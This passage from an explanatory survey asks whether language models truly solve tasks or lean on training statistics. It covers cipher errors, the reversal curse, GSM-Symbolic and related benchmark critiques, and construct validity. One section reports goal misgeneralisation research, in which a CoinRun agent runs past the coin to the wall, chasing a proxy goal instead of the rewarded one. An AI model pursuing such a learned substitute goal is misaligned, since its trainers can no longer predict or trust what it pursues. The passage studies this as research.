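- The network is still solving next-word prediction, whatever the prompt requests.
- The network solves the requested task, but with a bias towards probable text left over from training.

The causal claim is about how the network was trained, and it could be true whether the network now decodes ciphers or only continues text. The 2023 results give it some support, because McCoy and colleagues predicted the effects from the training problem. But every model they tested had learned by predicting the next word, so they had no models trained another way for comparison.

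The claim that the network is still predicting words is true in one sense, because it outputs probabilities for the next word. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (Grzankowski, Downes and Forber, 2024) quotes the computer scientist Murray Shanahan, who calls this "an engineering fact". In this sense, the claim would also be true of a network that decoded every cipher perfectly, so no test result can count for or against it. The claim can be tested only if it means that the network's probabilities match the text that would come next. GPT-4's output "changed" is evidence against that, because it was a poor forecast of what would follow the coded message.

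GPT-4's 2023 results on rot-13 fit the description of a biased solution to the requested task, because its replies were usually a few characters away from the right answer. On rot-10, many replies had nothing to do with the message, and GPT-4 seems to have written likely English instead of decoding the cipher. The results therefore don't support one answer for the whole network.

### What would isolate the cause

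McCoy and colleagues expect other ways of modelling text to produce the same effects, but leave testing this to future work. A masked diffusion model is the natural comparison. During its training, a program hides a random proportion of the words in each passage, and the network predicts the hidden words from the visible ones on both sides.

According to *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025), the main difference from an ordinary language model is the order in which the network breaks a passage down. An ordinary model goes from left to right, while a diffusion model uses random orders. For a passage of two words,

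P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) = P(w₂) × P(w₁ | w₂),

because both sides equal the probability of the whole passage. Perfect models of the two kinds would therefore agree about how probable every sentence is. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) makes a similar point, that writing a document one token at a time is statistically equivalent to generating the whole document.

The Bayesian argument uses only the probability of the whole answer, so it predicts that autoregressive and diffusion models will both favour probable answers. If a diffusion model trained on the same text also wrote "changed" for "chanted", learning the statistics of English would explain the error better than next-word prediction in particular. If it didn't, the result would favour attributing the error to next-word prediction, as the phrase "embers of autoregression" does, over the Bayesian argument.

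Researchers have trained matched pairs of next-word and diffusion models, but the published comparisons don't measure accuracy on tasks with one right answer. Vicentino (2026), in *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models*, trained one of each on the same 50 million tokens of simple stories, for the same number of steps. The next-word model wrote fluent but repetitive stories, 99.8% of which began with the same word. The diffusion model's stories were much more varied but sometimes ungrammatical. The training objective can therefore change what a network writes even when the data stay the same. Vicentino's other findings concern training speed and convergence.

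Research on the "reversal curse" gives stronger evidence that an objective can cause a specific error. A model trained on sentences in which "Paris" always comes before "France" may be able to say which country Paris is the capital of, but not what the capital of France is. In *The Factorization Curse*, Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024) trained networks on invented key-value pairs, using different tokens in every pair so that token statistics couldn't help. They then asked the networks for the value given the key (forward) or the key given the value (backward).

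| Training objective | Forward accuracy | Backward accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the next token | 100% | 0% |
| Predict the next token, with every sequence also given in reverse | 100% | 0% |
| Fill in a fixed proportion of hidden tokens | 21% | 22% |
| Fill in a proportion that varies at random | 100% | 100% |

The main experiments used different architectures for different objectives, but Kitouni and colleagues found consistent results when they used one architecture for all of them. In another test, the networks learned the birth dates of 10,000 fictional people. Networks trained with either next-token prediction or random-proportion filling recalled dates perfectly when given names. When given dates and tested on names, those trained with next-token prediction scored 0% and those trained with random-proportion filling scored 68%.

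*An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) had proposed a reason for the reversal curse. If *a* always comes before *b* in the training text, next-word prediction trains the network to raise P(b | a), but nothing ensures that it also learns P(a | b). The teleological approach should be able to predict this kind of error, which depends on predicting the *next* word. But the error doesn't show whether the same objective causes the tendency to favour plausible answers, because in the invented pairs no answer was more plausible than another.

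Two experiments would test the causal claim more directly. To test whether the statistics of English cause a network to favour likely sentences, researchers could train one network to decode ordinary sentences and another to decode random strings of letters. The second network would have no likely sentences to favour, so it should do equally well on ordinary and strange messages. To test the effect of task frequency, they could keep the objective fixed and swap the number of rot-12 and rot-13 examples in the training text. If frequency is the cause, the network's accuracy on the two ciphers should also swap.

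Such networks would have to get some messages right. In preliminary tests by McCoy and colleagues, two smaller models, OLMo and Llama 2, scored 0% on most of the tasks. Small networks trained from scratch would probably need many cipher examples in their training text, which would make them less like the models whose errors the experiment is meant to explain.

### Reading purpose from origin

Biologists have argued for decades about how far a trait's origin explains it. The best-known critique in this debate is *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (1979), by Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin. Spandrels are the tapering triangular spaces between the arches that support a dome. Any dome built on rounded arches has them, whether or not the builder wants mosaics. In St Mark's Basilica in Venice, mosaics fit these spaces so well that a visitor might think the architect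 designed the spaces to hold them.

Gould and Lewontin accused many of their colleagues of adaptationism, the habit of dividing an organism into traits and inventing a useful purpose for each, then inventing another if the first failed. They argued that a trait may instead be a by-product, a result of how the body develops, or an accident. McCoy and colleagues cite this criticism when they acknowledge that explanations by purpose can be incomplete or misleading.

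All these alternatives have parallels in networks. The hundred BERTs were trained on the same problem, but some got sentences right that others got wrong because of chance differences between their training runs. GPT-4's trouble with second-letter acronyms may be a by-product of how its software divides words into tokens. When GPT-4 did worse on rot-13 than on the less common rot-1, the researchers suggested that the type of document mattered as well as the number of documents. That may be right, but they offered this explanation after their first one had failed to fit the result.

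The best reply is that researchers know far more about a network's origin than biologists know about an animal's. They can also train the network again under a different objective, as Kitouni and colleagues did, whereas biologists cannot rerun human evolution under different conditions. The criticism is much weaker against a prediction made before the test, such as the restoration of "changed", than against an explanation supplied afterwards.

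The reply supports the causal claim, but it doesn't show that the network's present function is to predict words. Similarly, the human spine's origin in animals that walked on all fours doesn't make walking that way its function today.

### "Just" a next-token predictor

Grzankowski and colleagues, who are philosophers, deny that language models are *just* next-token predictors. They first ask why nobody goes further and says that a language model only crunches numbers. They answer that training optimises the arithmetic for predicting words, which gives it a new function. Later training optimises the same network for answering questions and giving advice, so by the same reasoning it gains further functions.

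They illustrate this with two household products. Play-Doh was originally a wallpaper cleaner. Children began to play with it, and the manufacturer then added colours and moulds, so it became a toy. WD-40 was designed to displace water. Many people use it as a lubricant, but Grzankowski and colleagues find little evidence that the company has changed the basic formula to make it lubricate better. In their view, it is still only a water displacer, because a thing gains a new function by being developed further for a new use, not just by being used that way.

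This test is less favourable to GPT-4 than they suggest. OpenAI trained GPT-4 to be a useful assistant, so people who use it as one are using it for its intended purpose. But nobody outside the company has evidence that OpenAI trained it to decode rot-12, so people who use it to decode rare ciphers may be using it for something it wasn't built to do.

The philosophers' other argument is that next-token prediction alone can't explain why models know different things. Suppose one model has learned to answer questions about baseball and another to give baking advice. Both predict tokens, but the first knows about pitchers in the 1970s and not about whisking eggs. The philosophers compare people who explain a model only by next-token prediction to biologists who hold that natural selection acts only on genes. Some genes spread by copying themselves at the expense of the organism's other genes,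 and a biologist who considers only competition between genes can't explain the damage this does to the organism. Similarly, a model assembles its text from tokens, but it has also learned how sentences and paragraphs fit together.

McCoy and colleagues can accept nearly all of this. They never appeal to the objective alone, because Anderson's method also requires a description of the environment. The baseball model has information about pitchers because it was trained on text about baseball. They also describe their approach as complementary to the study of representations and processing. The two sides disagree mainly over which description is more useful, and that depends on the question. Calling a model an assistant helps users predict what it will do when things go well, while calling it a next-word predictor better explains why "chanted" might come out as "changed".

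A new function also doesn't remove the effects of the old one. Human spines still ache after millions of years of selection for upright walking. If Play-Doh had kept some awkward property from its time as a cleaner, its history would explain that property no matter how widely it was used as a toy.

Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* objects that calling an AI "just" a next-token predictor confuses levels of optimisation. Evolution shaped the human brain for survival and reproduction, but a person doing a sum is thinking about numbers, not reproduction. Likewise, training a network to predict words doesn't mean that its internal steps are about which word comes next. This is a good argument against the claim that the network must still be solving next-word prediction in any interesting sense. It doesn't challenge the causal claim that training shapes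 a network's strengths and weaknesses, and the essay even allows that those of both people and AI systems depend on their histories.

### An agent that ran past the coin

It is hard to tell whether a language model has learned a different task from the one it was trained on, because nobody can fully specify the text it learned from. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) studied the question in video games, where they could control the environment.

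A network was trained to play CoinRun, a game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Training used reinforcement learning, which makes choices that lead to reward more likely. The network earned 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall.

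The network learned to reach the coin reliably. Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places. The character still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, where a network keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue something other than the reward it was trained on.

Either running to the right or heading for the wall would explain this behaviour, so the researchers made the wall permeable to tell the two goals apart. The character reached the wall in 114 cases and carried on through it every time. Another part of the system, which estimates future reward, gave its highest estimates when the character was touching the wall, so the two parts had learned different substitutes for the coin.

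In a maze experiment, a network trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Either choice was consistent with its training, because the target had always been both yellow and a line.

A raw score can make this kind of failure look like partial success. In a replication called *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59% of the levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.5%. The small difference may only reflect the trained agent's greater skill at avoiding lava and monsters.

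These experiments show that a network can learn a different task from the one it was trained on, and that a well-chosen behavioural test can reveal the difference. But this conclusion depends on what we count as the training problem. If the problem was to reach the coin, the network learned something else. If the problem includes the environment, as Anderson's method requires, then reaching the coin and running to the right were the same problem on every level the network had seen, and the network solved it well.

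Small changes to the training levels had a large effect on what the network pursued. When 2% of the training levels had the coin in a random place, the network was far more likely to go for the coin in the test. Another replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), found that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level during training was enough to make the network pursue coins anywhere.

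This is evidence against inferring a language model's present task from its training objective alone, because even a researcher who knows exactly what earned the reward may not know what the network learned to do. It also supports McCoy and colleagues' use of the training problem to choose what to test. Knowing that the coin was always on the right doesn't prove that the network ignores coins, but it is a strong reason to test the network with the coin somewhere else.

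### What later training changes

McCoy and colleagues focused on next-word prediction because it was by far the longest phase of training. Developers have since put much more of their effort into reinforcement learning, so this reason is weaker now than in 2023.

Even reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), an older method that trains a model to produce replies people rate highly, measurably affected next-word prediction. *Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) compared RLHF versions of Llama 2 and OLMo with their base models on nine collections of text. The RLHF models were consistently worse at predicting the next word, even in conversations between users and assistants, and they remained worse after both kinds of model received further training on the type of text in the test.

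The most direct evidence against the claim that a chatbot is still solving next-word prediction is that its next-word probabilities are worse forecasts of what people write than its base model's. The results don't show that the chatbot has completely lost the ability to predict what people write. Li and colleagues say only that recovering this ability isn't trivial.

RLHF also changed which text was probable for the models. When the RLHF models continued their own writing, the most likely token had an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with well below 0.7 for the base models. In a test where each model wrote 100 replies to each of 80 prompts, the most common ten-token phrase appeared in an average of 60% of an RLHF model's replies to the same prompt. A chatbot's errors might therefore lean towards its own stock phrases as well as common web text. McCoy and colleagues' measure could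 miss this, because they estimated probability with GPT-2, which had no RLHF training.

Training for reasoning introduces a goal other than prediction. *A Tutorial on LLM Reasoning* (2025) suggests that OpenAI's o1 probably learned by maximising reward as well as reducing prediction error. Garrin McGoldrick, as summarised by the blogger Stephen Downes, illustrates the difference with two chess systems. One predicts the move a grandmaster would play. The other chooses the move most likely to win, and learns partly from games it generated itself. Both output a move, but McGoldrick thinks it would be strange to call the second system a predictor.

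For ciphers, the reward would favour "chanted" no matter how unlikely the sentence was. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), the follow-up study of o1, found that accuracy was much higher but the familiar patterns of error remained.

Higher accuracy wouldn't show that the bias towards English had gone, because better decoding could also raise accuracy. In the invented example from earlier, English favoured "changed" by 50 to 1 and the cipher favoured "chanted" by 12 to 1, so the model wrote "changed". If reward training improved the decoding until the cipher favoured "chanted" by 1,000 to 1, the model would favour "chanted", the correct word, by 20 to 1 with its bias unchanged. If training instead left the decoding alone and cut the bias to 5 to 1, the model would favour "chanted" by 2.4 to 1.

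A researcher could separate these cases by hiding the fifth letter of the coded word, the only one that distinguishes "chanted" from "changed". The coded word would then fit both equally well, and the probabilities the model gave them would show which one it was biased towards. Running this test on a base model and on versions of it from each later stage would show what each stage had changed.

The system people use may also include more than the network. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) accepts that current models are next-token predictors at the level of mechanism, but recommends describing the whole deployed system, including its tools and the way it selects words. One of its examples, GeneGPT, connects a language model to online genetics databases. GeneGPT scored 0.83 on a genomics benchmark, while models without such tools scored between 0 and 0.44. If a chatbot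 decodes rot-12 by writing and running a short program, the program will shift the letters correctly however odd the message is. The network's leaning could still affect whether it writes the right program or copies the result accurately.

The teleological approach can cover all these training stages, but each stage makes the approach harder for outsiders to apply. Outsiders know that models are trained to predict the next word, and they can get a rough idea of the training text from samples of the web. But companies seldom publish which tasks they rewarded, or how often. If a newer model decodes rot-12 well, its developers may have trained it on ciphers, or it may have learned a general way of following rules from other problems. Without knowing which, an outsider can't tell whether to expect the same accuracy on a task the developers didn't reward.

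## Which controlled tests separate solving a task from matching patterns

Outsiders may not know how developers trained a model, but they can still change a task in a controlled way and check whether the model's accuracy drops. The change should make some narrower method fail while a general method still works. Researchers have mainly used four designs: writing new questions of the same kind, altering the wording and numbers of old questions, changing the rules of the task, and giving the model new data to learn from.

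Much of this work uses GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 school arithmetic problems that OpenAI published in 2021. The problems need only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, but most take several steps. Because they are widely available on the web, many models have probably trained on some of them.

### New questions of the same kind

A model that had only stored the answers to GSM8K would fail on unpublished problems. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) tested for this in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* using GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems that people wrote without help from language models.

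The comparison is fair only if the new problems are as hard as the old ones. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and wrote a new one that took a given number of steps to solve. The researchers discarded any problem to which a second person found a different answer, then removed others until the answers in the two sets were of similar size. People asked to pick the one new problem out of five were right 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 problems from GSM8K or 4.4 from GSM1k, so the new set may be slightly easier.

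In the latest version of the paper, the largest drop in accuracy from the old problems to the new ones is 8%, though an online summary of the study by Zhang and colleagues still gives 13%. Nearly all the Phi and Mistral models did worse on the new problems. The leading models of the time, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, did about equally well on both sets.

Memorisation seems to explain part of the drop. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K tended to lose more accuracy on the new problems, with a rank correlation of about 0.6. But Phi-2, which lost 6%, still solved over half of the new problems, and memorised answers to GSM8K would not have helped it do that.

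Mistral Large was the only Mistral model that showed no sign of overfitting: it did no better on the published GSM8K problems than on similar new ones. Zhang and colleagues doubt that the company kept GSM8K out of the training text for its largest model alone. They therefore lean towards the view that a strong enough model learns to solve such problems in general, even if it has also seen the test.

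Good results on new questions can't rule out a shortcut that works equally well on the old and new ones. BERT's shortcuts also worked on unseen MNLI questions, and showed up only when it was tested on HANS. The same could happen with new GSM8K-style questions, because someone who has just read three GSM8K problems will probably write a fourth with similar phrases and a similar story. The design also has little left to measure in newer models, because the best reported scores on GSM8K were already over 95% by June 2024.

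### New names and numbers

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models depend on the details of a familiar question. It turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates, with blanks for the names and numbers, and generated 50 versions of each. A model that recognised a problem by its exact wording should do worse on the new versions, even though the solution steps are the same.

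The researchers, most of them at Apple, tested 25 models. They also made harder versions by adding clauses that require more calculation. In a problem about the cost of a phone call, for example, they added a second price cut after 25 minutes and then a discount for bills over $10. A further version contained a clause that had no bearing on the answer. The results for four of the models were:

| Model | Original 100 problems | New names and numbers | Two clauses added | Irrelevant clause added |
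|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85% | 81% | 38% | 18% |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87% | 79% | 42% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 95% | 88% | 63% |
| o1-preview | 96% | 93% | 94% | 77% |

Changing the numbers in the problems reduced the models' accuracy more than changing the names. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were probably matching problems to similar ones in their training data rather than reasoning.

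The conclusion depends partly on whether the drops are larger than chance would produce. Mirzadeh and colleagues compared the 50 new scores with the score on the original 100 problems, as if the original score were exact. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025) objected in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts) that the original score also comes from a sample. A model that can solve 90% of all such problems will often score anywhere between 84% and 96% on a sample of 100.

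Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results aren't significant on these assumptions but reject the assumptions. They argue that someone who understands a problem should get every renamed version right, and someone who doesn't should get every version wrong. Gemma2-9B sometimes solved a problem but failed on the same problem with different names. This is good evidence that the model isn't a solver that never slips, but a model that used the right method and occasionally slipped would also be inconsistent. Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that people slip too, but assume, without testing anyone, that people would very rarely do so on such easy problems.

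*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) repeated the experiment with 20 of the original models, all openly available. Its statistical method accounts for some problems being harder than others and for the 50 versions of a problem not being independent tests. Only 8 of the 20 models showed a significant change in accuracy.

They also found that the new versions tended to contain larger numbers than the originals. To measure this, they added up the logarithms of the whole numbers in each problem:

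γ = Σ log₁₀ n.

Making one number ten times larger therefore adds 1 to γ. Controlling for γ made the difference between the old and new versions non-significant in four of the eight models.

Mirzadeh and colleagues anticipated that arithmetic might matter, so they checked the equations Gemma2-9b-it wrote in its solutions. It got 98.9% of them right on GSM8K and 98.3% on the new versions. If a solution takes four equations and one error spoils it, this difference would lower accuracy by only about 2 percentage points, but Gemma2-9b-it's accuracy fell by about 8. However, larger numbers could also affect how a model sets up a problem, and checking the equations wouldn't detect that.

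Długosz and colleagues then gave the eight models four other kinds of prompt. Two asked for a solution in words, and two for a short program that would do the sums. Five of the eight models no longer showed a significant difference with any of these prompts. Phi-2 still showed one when it answered in words, but not when it wrote a program, which suggests that its trouble was largely with arithmetic. The causes seem to vary from model to model, so one explanation is unlikely to fit all 25.

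The effect of new numbers may also depend on the language of the problem. The MGSM-Pro benchmark applies the same method in nine languages. Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, reports that changing the digits caused large drops in performance in many languages with little training text. The arithmetic is the same in every language, so difficulty with calculation is unlikely to fully explain these drops.

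### Added clauses

Adding relevant clauses makes a problem both harder and less familiar, so a lower score can't show which change caused it. The pattern of scores provides a little more evidence. If a model had a general method and a fixed chance of error at each step, each additional step should reduce accuracy by the same proportion. Gemma2-9b-it's accuracy fell from 79% to 68% with one added clause and to 42% with two, so the second clause reduced accuracy by a much larger proportion. However, an added clause doesn't always add exactly one step, and the second one may be harder to handle.

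Adding an irrelevant clause to a problem is a better test, because the correct calculation stays the same. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday. Five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average, which doesn't change the total of 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. Both o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five and answered 185.

Mirzadeh and colleagues think that models tend to convert statements into operations without understanding them. This explanation predicts which wrong answer a model will give, as well as that it will fail, so it is easier to test than a general claim that models can't reason. But the clause could also mislead a reader who understands the problem. People usually mention facts because they matter, so a reader might suppose that the small kiwis weren't meant to count.

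*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tested this explanation in March 2026. Apple hadn't released its problems with irrelevant clauses, so the post used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to write new ones. GPT-5.5 then judged whether each clause was irrelevant. It rejected, for instance, a statement that officials had reclassified three of a basketball player's baskets as two-pointers, which could change the total. Only 117 of the 945 problems passed.

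On the full set, the drop in accuracy was close to what Apple had reported. On the 117 problems, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost between 0 and 2 percentage points, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. The GPT-4o result is the most informative because Apple had tested that model too, so progress between models can't explain why its deficit disappeared.

However, with only 117 problems, the experiment could easily miss a real drop of a few points. GPT-5.5 may also have rejected clauses because they tend to mislead language models, not because they would mislead a careful person. If so, the selection removed the problems the test needed. When Claude Opus 4.6 judged the same clauses, it agreed only moderately with GPT-5.5, and the two kept very different shares of the problems (12% and 36%). People would be better judges, particularly if they also solved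 the problems.

Ambiguity doesn't explain every error in the original study either. One problem gave current prices, asked what a shopper should pay now, and mentioned that prices had been 10% lower last year. OpenAI's o1-preview reduced all the prices by 10%. Irrelevant changes can still affect newer models. In Jiang and Zhai's experiment, rewording the longest problems made GPT-5.4 much less accurate.

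### Changed rules

A model could pass all these tests with a method that works only under the usual rules. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) therefore kept the general procedure the same but changed the rules. They describe a task as a function f_w(x), where x is the input and w is the set of rules, and they varied w, whereas most tests vary x.

Addition is the simplest example. We normally add in base 10, carrying when a column reaches ten. In base 9, we carry at nine, so 47 + 35 is 83 instead of 82. Someone who understands carrying can work out both answers, but someone who has only memorised ordinary sums can't work out the base-9 one. The test needs sums whose answers differ between the bases, because a sum like 12 + 13, which is 25 in both, can't distinguish the two people.

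Wu and colleagues built eleven pairs of tasks in this way. Among other things, models had to:

- run and write programs in an invented version of the language Python that counts list positions from 1 instead of 0
- draw conclusions from premises that contradict common sense
- find chords on a guitar with unusual tuning
- judge whether chess openings were legal after the knights and bishops had swapped places
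- draw familiar objects upside down.

A model might fail these tests because it didn't understand the new rule. Wu and colleagues therefore gave the models a second, much easier task that depended on the same rule. For base 9, they asked for the number after a given one. A model that has understood the rule should say that 10 comes after 8. For the invented Python, they asked for simple items such as character 4 of "qrstu", which is "u" in real Python, where counting starts from 0, and "t" in the invented version. If a model passes this check but fails the main task, it probably didn't fail because it misunderstood the prompt.

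The researchers tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 1.3 and PaLM 2. The models usually did better than chance under the new rules, but consistently and substantially worse than under the familiar ones. In arithmetic, accuracy sometimes fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. GPT-4 usually passed the checks. When asked for upside-down drawings, it passed the check but still drew a house the right way up.

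These results show that the models weren't using a method that works equally well under any rules. They also count against pure memorisation of the familiar version, which would have left the models at chance under the new rules. Wu and colleagues conclude that general skill and narrow habits coexist. As evidence, they found that models that did better under the usual rules generally also did better under the new ones, and that harder versions of a task were harder under both.

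This comparison again depends mainly on the assumption that the tasks are equally difficult. Base 11 needs an extra digit, and sums in base 9 are on average slightly longer than in base 10. But all four models did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11. The number of digits can't explain these results, because base 16 needs six extra digits and base 11 only one. The results can be explained by how often each base appears in text, as McCoy and colleagues found for shift ciphers. Similarly, among altered guitar tunings, GPT-4 did best on one that guitarists often use.

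Worked examples narrowed the gap in addition but didn't close it. With up to 16 examples in the prompt, GPT-4 was still much less accurate in bases 9, 11 and 16 than in base 10, and the benefit of adding more was levelling off. This makes it unlikely that the original instructions were just too brief.

A good score under changed rules can also be misleading, because a model may have turned the problem back into a familiar one. In the logic task, the researchers replaced some words to make the premises false, so a problem about dogs might become one about headphones. A model could change "headphones" back to "dogs" and solve a problem it had seen before. This shortcut is harder to use with the invented Python. A model can't just subtract 1 from every position, because Python's dictionaries use the same notation to look up entries by name or number, and those numbers shouldn't change.

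All four models are long out of date, so their scores aren't evidence about current ones. The design is still useful, and a researcher who applied it to a newer model could learn more by also classifying the wrong answers. A model that kept answering 82 to 47 + 35 in base 9 would be adding in base 10, while one whose errors were scattered might be attempting base 9 and making mistakes.

### Learning from new data

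Changing the rules of a task shows how a finished model handles the new version. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) examined how a model learns. A small amount of data fits many rules, so a learner has to favour some rules over others. This preference is called an inductive bias. For example, a physicist who knows Newton's laws will interpret a few measurements of a planet very differently from someone who knows only the shapes of orbits.

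Vafa and colleagues simulated planets moving around suns and trained a Transformer to predict each planet's next position. The network had 109 million parameters and learned from 10 million sequences. Its predictions explained over 99.99% of the variation in position for solar systems it hadn't seen.

This alone doesn't show that the network had learned Newtonian mechanics. The astronomer Johannes Kepler could predict orbits accurately by treating them as ellipses, decades before Newton explained them by a force. In the simulations, as in Newton's theory, the bodies' masses, relative positions and relative velocities determine what happens next. Vafa and colleagues call this information the state.

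To test whether the network relied on the state, they followed these steps:

1. They created 100 small datasets in which the correct output was a simple function of the state.
2. They trained the network further on each dataset separately, starting from the version that could predict orbits.
3. They examined its outputs for sequences that weren't in the dataset, and checked whether it treated similar states similarly.
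4. They compared the results with those of a model that received the state directly.

The network often gave similar outputs for very different states and different outputs for very similar ones. It had learned to predict orbits without developing a tendency towards rules based on Newton's quantities.

The researchers also trained it to predict the force between a planet and its sun. According to Newton, this force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. They then used a program to search for a formula that fit the network's predictions for each of five samples of solar systems. The program found five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't include the distance. The same program recovered Newton's law every time from the predictions of the model that received the state.

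The data may explain part of this failure. The simulated planets had no effect on one another, and a planet's own mass makes almost no difference to its path around a much heavier sun. A network that is given only positions can therefore hardly infer the planet's mass, m₂, which it would need to calculate the force. But it could calculate the distance from the positions, and three of the five formulas also omit distance.

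Vafa and colleagues ran similar tests with the board game Othello. Several kinds of network learned to predict moves from records of games, and about 90% of their top predictions were legal. A network that had learned to track the board should treat two games alike in a new task if they led to the same position. On this measure, where 1 is perfect, the Transformer scored 0.70 and an identical network with no Othello training scored 0.71.

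The errors suggested that the networks had learned which moves were legal rather than the full state of the board. When the researchers trained the networks to reproduce the board, the networks often got some squares wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed the same legal moves as the right one. In other new tasks, the networks also tended to treat different boards alike if they allowed the same next moves. This is consistent with the training task, because predicting a legal move only requires knowing which moves are legal.

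This design can rule out that a network will use a particular account of the world when it learns something new, but the original network might still compute something like the board or the force that further training fails to use. Vafa and colleagues regard the method as a test of how a network learns, not of a fixed set of parameters. Their main experiments also used small, specialised networks, so the result might not hold for a large chatbot trained on physics textbooks.

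### What makes a score measure an ability

Mirzadeh and colleagues set out to measure reasoning, but Długosz and colleagues found that the test partly measured difficulty with larger numbers. Psychologists say a test has construct validity if it measures what it is supposed to measure. A construct is a quantity that people can't measure directly the way they measure height, such as intelligence or, in this case, the ability to reason.

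*Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) describes several kinds of validity to check. A test has face validity if it looks like a reasonable test of the ability, and content validity if it covers all the important parts of that ability. Its scores should also agree with scores from other tests of the same ability (convergent validity), but not with scores from tests of something else (discriminant validity).

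GPT-4's cipher results show how a score can fail these checks. The model decoded most rot-3 messages but hardly any rot-2 ones. Decoding rot-3 has face validity because it looks like a fair test of whether a model can shift letters, but two tests of the same ability shouldn't give such different results.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies the same reasoning to collections of benchmarks. If MATH, FrontierMath and other tests all measure mathematical reasoning, models that do well on one should tend to do well on the others. The simplest statistical version treats each score as a mixture of a shared ability and errors specific to that test. But two tests will also agree if the same shortcut works on both, or if both have leaked into the training text, so agreement alone doesn't show that they measure mathematical reasoning. The controlled designs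 help here because they separate properties that usually occur together, such as how familiar a question is and how easy it is.

Researchers sometimes disagree about what ability a test should measure. In *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding*, Porada (2025) studied tests of coreference, which is when two expressions refer to the same thing. In "Robert woke up at 9 a.m. before he went to school", a reader has to work out that "he" is Robert. Porada found that benchmarks define coreference differently and rank the same models in different orders, so which of two models is better at coreference can depend on the definition. Porada also found that language models did well on the standard tests but often failed after slight changes that would be unlikely to trouble a person.

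### Why "pattern matching" has to be a specific procedure

The designs can test a claim about how a model works only if the claim predicts particular answers. Each of the following procedures does:

| Rival procedure | What it predicts | Test that could exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling stored answers to published problems | Failure on unpublished problems of the same kind | GSM1k |
| Finding a stored solution by the exact wording of the problem | Failure when only the names change | GSM-Symbolic |
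| Using every number in the problem | 185 kiwis instead of 190 | Irrelevant clauses |
| Adding in base 10 whatever the prompt says | 82 as the answer to 47 + 35 in base 9 | Changed rules |
| Keeping track only of which moves are legal | Treating different boards alike if they allow the same moves | Inductive-bias probe |

A model can fail one of these tests for a reason other than the procedure listed in that test's row, so its wrong answers matter as well as its score. HANS was convincing because the networks gave the wrong answers that the suspected shortcuts predicted. A model that passes a test might still be using a narrow procedure from another row. For example, a model that has memorised only base-10 sums could do well on GSM1k, where all the problems are in base 10.

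The term "pattern matching" alone gives no such prediction. Mirzadeh and colleagues use it to mean searching for the closest examples in the training data, but they add that models can also match more abstract reasoning steps. On that definition, a model that fails when the numbers change was matching a pattern that included the numbers, while one that succeeds, as GPT-4o did, was matching a more abstract pattern. Adding in columns and carrying is also a pattern that children learn from examples, and it works for any whole numbers. If using it counts as pattern matching, a model can match patterns and solve the task at the same time, and no test could tell the two apart.

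"Genuine reasoning" also needs a precise definition. If it means never making a mistake on a renamed problem, a single mistake rules it out, but most people would fail too. Anyone who uses a definition that allows some mistakes has to say roughly how many, and on which problems.

If a model regularly answers that Oliver has 190 kiwis, it is leaving out the irrelevant number in the problem. That would refute the claim that the model uses every number in a problem, but not the claim that it is a pattern matcher.

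## Whether the probability effects survive reasoning training

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and those steps could remove the effects that McCoy and colleagues found. A model that works out "chanted" one letter at a time doesn't need to guess the word. Whether the effects disappear depends on how the model uses its steps. Researchers first examined this in models that wrote steps only because they were prompted to.

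### What written steps do to a cipher

In *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy had GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3.1 decode single words in all 25 shift ciphers, after showing them an example worked letter by letter. Every word had seven letters and two GPT-4 tokens, so differences in token count couldn't affect GPT-4's results. The words ranged from common ones, such as "mariner", to meaningless strings, such as "xcbrouw".

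The researchers considered four processes that might lie behind the written steps:

| Process | Pattern it predicts |
|---|---|
| Applying the rule exactly | 100% accuracy everywhere |
| Applying the rule with some chance of error at each place counted | Lower accuracy when there are more places to count |
| Recalling a cipher from training | High accuracy at common shifts, above all 13 |
| Choosing the most probable answer given the message | Higher accuracy on common words |

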